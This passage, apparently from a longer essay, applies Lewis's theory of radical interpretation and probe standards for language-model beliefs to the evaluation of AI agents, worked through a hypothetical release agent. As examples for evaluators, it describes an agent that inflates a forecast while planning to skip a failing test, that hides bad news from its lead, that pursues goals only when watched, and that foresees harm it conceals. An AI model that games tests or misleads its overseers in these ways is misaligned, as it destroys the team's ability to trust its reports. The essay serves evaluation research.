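To apply the Manifestation Principle to the Monday forecast, an evaluator has to know whether the agent's desires give it a reason to exaggerate. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before interpreting his words, treating his speech at first as one more kind of behaviour. That order suits a forecast that can influence the release, because the evaluator doesn't start by assuming that the forecast is sincere.

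Charity is safer when attributing beliefs than when attributing goals. Davidson, as Lewis quotes him, looks for an interpretation on which the speaker is "a lover of the good". A safety evaluator can't assume this about an AI agent, because the evaluation is meant to test it. Lewis's more careful version assumes only that Karl and his interpreters share some basic values, which lead to different desires when combined with different beliefs. Shared basic values are plausible for two people who grew up in similar ways, but much less so for a person and a language model.

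The principles may also be too easy to satisfy. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that, on one reading, any behaviour would confirm Charity and Rationalization, so they would add nothing to the physical facts about Karl.

### Why fitting the behaviour is not enough

Lewis, in *New Work* (1983), gave a more precise version of this worry. Suppose the release agent never hears from customers, and files fixes that will either help or harm them. Two accounts of the agent might look like this:

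| | Customers benefit | Customers suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible account: probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sensible account: value to the agent | 10 | −10 |
| Perverse account: probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Perverse account: value to the agent | −10 | 10 |

On both accounts, filing the fixes has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so both predict the same behaviour. But on the perverse account, the agent expects to harm customers and wants to. Lewis proved, for a simple model of belief and desire, that an interpreter can always make such swaps between possible worlds that are alike in everything the subject observes and does. Letting the agent read customers' complaints would help distinguish these two accounts, but there will always be something else it never observes.

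Lewis therefore added a presumption in favour of beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the subject's history. He also presumed that people think in terms of fairly natural properties. Someone who has seen many green emeralds expects the next one to be green rather than "grue", a made-up property shared by green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that naturalness was only one of several such presumptions, and that they serve mainly to break ties between otherwise equally good interpretations.

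Naturalness should keep that minor role when we attribute goals to AI agents. "Wants the release to ship" is a more natural goal than "wants the release to ship in weeks when the lead is watching". But if developers rewarded the agent only in weeks when the lead was watching, training could have produced the second goal. An evaluator can reasonably start with the simpler attribution, but should also test the agent in a week when the lead is away.

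### Standards for beliefs inside a language model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for beliefs inside the model. It sets out four standards for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the beliefs a probe reads from a model to be mostly true on questions the model ought to be able to answer. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had probably detected a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

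Coherence requires beliefs to fit together logically and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. Researchers can test for this without knowing the right answers, but many things besides belief would also pass the test, such as a record of what most Westerners think.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Other researchers found that the direction in a model's activity that marks truth can differ between positive and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

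A model uses a state if it relies on that state when it produces its output. Suppose a researcher edits the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" to mark the sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that state as a belief.

These standards aren't enough when an agent can influence the outcomes it predicts. Suppose researchers train a probe on past releases, and it correctly identifies the ones that shipped. If the agent worked to get those releases out, a state that represents what it was aiming for could match the results as well as one that represents what it expected. The researchers would also have to test the probe on releases that the agent couldn't affect. Editing the state may not show which of the two it represents, because nobody knows exactly what role a belief plays in the model's overall computation.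 Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful to a model that is trying to deceive as to one that is trying to tell the truth.

They also assumed that language models don't plan far ahead and have no robust way to change the world. This assumption no longer holds for agents that write and submit code. Evaluators now have much more behaviour to learn from, but they also have to account for what the agent can influence.

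### List the agent's options and influence paths first

Lewis's Rationalization Principle compares what an agent did with what it could have done, so an evaluator who gets the options wrong will probably get the reasons wrong too. Elliott notes that Lewis counted something as an option only if the agent can make it true at will. The release agent can submit a fix at will but can't ship the release at will. An evaluator who listed "ship the release" as an option would conclude, whenever the release slipped, that the agent had chosen to let it slip.

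The list also shows when an agent's inaction provides no evidence about its goals. If a release agent's write access expired on Monday, filing no fixes all week doesn't show that it is indifferent to the release, because it had no way to file any.

Nobody can write a complete list of a capable agent's options. For example, few people would have thought to list an attack on Hugging Face as an option for agents taking a test of hacking skills. If evaluators had to complete the list before attributing plans or goals to an agent, they could never attribute any.

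But an incomplete list is still useful if the evaluator publishes it with the attribution and revises both when the agent does something unexpected. The list should distinguish what the agent can do from what it believes it can do, because an agent that doesn't know it can message the lead has not chosen to keep quiet.

### Do not read a belief off a bet or forecast about something the agent can change

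Herrmann and Levinstein reject bets as a measure of a language model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Even when an agent cares about the reward, its bets and scored forecasts don't reliably show what it believes about events it can influence.

Suppose the release agent forecasts a 90 per cent chance of shipping. The lead takes this to mean that the agent thinks the code is in good shape, so she sends the extra tester home. But the agent thinks the code has a 50 per cent chance of passing the final tests, and its forecast is higher because it plans to mark a failing test to be skipped. The forecast may be accurate about the release, but the lead has inferred a belief about the code that the agent doesn't hold.

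If applied strictly, this restriction would rule out most of what agents tell us, because a capable agent can slightly influence many things. For example, a forecast of next month's server costs is still useful even if the agent's own computing adds slightly to them. If the scoring rule is known and the agent's influence is weak, an evaluator can calculate a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast strays from the truth.

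The evaluator can therefore use such a forecast after allowing for the agent's influence, and should report a range if the size of that influence is uncertain. For the release, the lead could ask what the chance would be if the agent did nothing more. She could also put the question to a copy of the agent without write access, and keep its answer from anyone who might act on it. These answers are still only statements, so she would have reason to check them against test results or a probe that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

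### Do not treat a self-prediction as a reason for the act it predicts

An agent's belief that it is likely to do something isn't by itself a reason to do it. The release agent may have predicted that it would skip the final tests, but skipped them because it wanted to ship on Friday. An evaluator who explained its behaviour entirely by the prediction would overlook that goal.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a man, Bob, who does seem to have a reason to consider predictions of his own acts. Researchers have a machine that predicts with 99 per cent accuracy what people will do, provided they don't see the prediction. If Bob sees a prediction that he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the figure is lower, he does. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, it isn't a fallacy for him to take them into account.

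The release agent might have a more ordinary reason of this kind. Suppose it announces that it will fix the login bug, so a colleague leaves the bug alone. The agent now has an extra reason to fix it, because nobody else will.

In these cases, though, the reason comes from an effect of the prediction, such as Bob's pleasure or the colleague's reliance on the agent. An evaluator can add that effect to the list of influence paths and use it to explain the act. The restriction also allows a prediction to cause an act without giving the agent a reason for it, as may happen when a language model continues a familiar script.

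Even with full information about Bob, the machine cannot show him a probability that is a good forecast. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they test an attribution by predicting an agent's behaviour. They should hide their prediction from the agent, because otherwise it may fail only because the agent reacted to it.

### Attribute a goal only if the agent adapts

An agent with a goal would change its means if circumstances changed, so an evaluator should look for a case where it does. This fits Lewis's theory as Elliott explains it, where an interpretation has to match how the subject would behave after receiving different evidence as well as how it has behaved so far.

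Suppose the release agent restarts a stalled build every morning, and the releases usually ship on time. The team then moves its builds to a new server, where restarting them does nothing, and tells the agent this. If the agent keeps restarting builds and never tries anything else, it is probably following a routine. An evaluator who had watched the agent only on the old server might have attributed to it the goal of shipping.

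Dung would still accept that a habit can reflect a preference between outcomes, since the agent may have learned it from results that were good for the agent. That is a reasonable account of how the habit arose, but the team shouldn't expect the agent to find a new way to ship the release.

The restriction can also hide a real goal. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, may want many things they can't act to get. Similarly, if the evaluator removes the release agent's only way to help, the agent's inaction doesn't show that it lacks the goal. It is better to remove one path at a time and leave another that the agent knows about and can use. If no other path exists, the evaluator should record the goal as untested rather than absent.

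An agent may also fail to adapt because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that allows for this. Researchers first measure what an agent can do in controlled settings. They then work out the best result it could achieve with those abilities and compare its actual behaviour with that result.

Sometimes a single copy of an agent is faulty. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares such cases to a defective pocket calculator. We interpret one of its internal states as storing a certain number because that is what the state does in other calculators of the same model. An evaluator could likewise look at how other copies of the release agent adapt. But the evaluator would then have to decide which copies belong to the same kind, because two copies of one model may have different goals if their instructions differ.

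### Attribute no more foresight than the agent has shown

Dennett tells interpreters to start by assuming that a system is perfectly rational. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, this means the interpreter at first assumes the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, although in practice only the implications that bear on its current situation matter. When an agent has a lot of influence, this assumption makes it too easy to conclude that the agent foresaw and accepted every effect of its actions.

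Suppose the release agent renames a file, and three weeks later a colleague's monthly report fails because it relied on the old name. The agent may not have foreseen this. If an agent foresees each step in a chain of effects nine times out of ten, and its errors are independent, it will foresee all ten steps of a ten-step chain only about 35 per cent of the time. An evaluator who assumed perfect foresight would still conclude that the agent was willing to let the report fail.

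Lewis's theory requires less rationality than Dennett assumes at the start. Lewis doubted that any real person could store a probability and a value for every possible world, and Elliott shows that he required only a rough, "near-enough" rationality. Dung similarly treats planning as a matter of degree, depending on how far ahead a system can predict and how its decisions build on one another. An evaluator could measure the release agent's foresight by describing code changes to separate copies of the agent and asking what each change will break.

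The danger is that the evaluator could mistake a deliberate act for a clumsy one, because a capable agent may foresee more than anyone has tested or may hide what it foresees. The team can require a review before the agent renames any file because the agent might foresee the damage, without claiming that it did foresee it on Tuesday. The agent's logs could also justify that stronger claim. If they show that the agent searched for every use of the old name and opened the report's code before renaming the file, it probably knew what would happen.

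### Report every attribution that survives

Several attributions may pass all these tests. Davidson accepted that rival interpretations can make equally good sense of what a speaker says. Lewis agreed that when no interpretation fits all his principles perfectly, different compromises among those principles can lead to different interpretations.

Suppose two explanations remain for the release agent's fixes. It may want the release to ship, or it may want to please the team's lead. If the evaluator reports only the first, the team may never check whether the agent hides bad news from the lead.

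In his postscripts, Lewis suggests two ways to describe a person whom several interpretations fit equally well. One can attribute only what all the interpretations agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them contains. Under the cautious option, the team can rely on the claim that the release agent will try to get the release out when the lead wants it. The daring option would overstate what the evaluator knows, but it makes a good list of possibilities to guard against.

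Evaluators can't report every attribution that fits, because Lewis's swaps produce a perverse rival to every sensible account. Some rivals differ only in the scale used for the agent's values, as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. Evaluators can treat these as one account, and can exclude others by stating a presumption, such as one against goals that nothing in the agent's training would have encouraged. The report then needs to cover only the remaining accounts that differ in their predictions or in what they imply the team should do.

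Several explanations can fit an evaluator's evidence even if only one of them is true. Lewis might reply that two perfect interpretations can't both satisfy all the constraints. He believed that a proof that his constraints allowed two would show only that we had not yet found them all. But he was asking how the complete physical facts about a person determine that person's mind, and an evaluator has far fewer facts to work with.

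### Three explanations of the same fixes

In an illustrative calculation with invented numbers, an evaluator considers three explanations of why the release agent files fixes. The agent may want a good score for its forecast, want the release to ship, or do whatever it expects an agent in its position to do. The evaluator gives these explanations starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

One week, the team seals the agent's forecast and tells the agent that nobody will read or score it. The agent still files its fixes. The evaluator judges that this had a probability of 0.1 if the agent wants its score, 0.9 if it wants the release and 0.5 if it does what it expects such an agent to do. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the observation gives

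wants its score: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

wants the release: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

does what it expects: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

These products add up to 0.42. Dividing each of them by 0.42 gives the new probabilities, which are 0.12, 0.64 and 0.24.

In a later week, the team tells the agent that agents of its kind don't intervene in releases, and it stops filing fixes. An agent that wants the release would probably keep filing them. The evaluator therefore gives this observation a probability of only 0.2 if the agent wants the release, compared with 0.8 if it does what it expects such agents to do and 0.5 if it wants its score. The same calculation with these probabilities gives the last column of the table.

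| Explanation | At the start | After it files fixes with a sealed forecast | After it stops when told that such agents don't intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants its score | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| It wants the release | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| It does what it expects such an agent to do | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The evaluator can now say that the score is probably not what drives the agent, and that the team would be unwise to rely on a new scoring rule to change its behaviour. The evaluator can also make predictions without choosing one explanation. If the same likelihoods apply to another week with a sealed forecast and no message about other agents, the chance that the agent files fixes is

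0.16 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.57

But the explanation that the agent merely does what it expects such agents to do is as likely to be false as true, so the result doesn't justify asserting it. Nor does the result show that the agent doesn't want the release, since the probability that it does has risen slightly, to 0.34. To raise that probability to 0.9, the evaluator would need a further observation about 17 times as likely if the agent wants the release as if it doesn't.

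The ranking also depends on the starting probabilities. An evaluator who began with 0.4 for wanting the release and 0.1 for following expectations would end with 0.53 and 0.29, which reverses their order. The details of the test also matter. If the team had kept scoring the sealed forecast, an agent that wants a high score would still have had a reason to make the forecast come true. The first observation would then have had a likelihood of 0.9 instead of 0.1 under that explanation, and would have raised the explanation's probability from 0.50 to 0.55.

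A more serious problem is that the evaluator may have left out the right explanation. Perhaps the agent wants to do what the team wants, and took the message about other agents as a polite request to stop. Suppose the evaluator had given this explanation a starting probability of 0.1, reduced the others in proportion, and judged each observation 90 per cent likely if the explanation were true. Its probability would now be 0.36, compared with 0.32 for following expectations and 0.22 for wanting the release.

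The team could test this fourth explanation by telling the agent that such agents don't usually intervene, but that the team would like it to keep filing fixes. An agent that wants to do what the team wants should continue. If it stops, the evaluator has stronger evidence that it follows its expectations about other agents, though the agent might also have doubted that the team was sincere.
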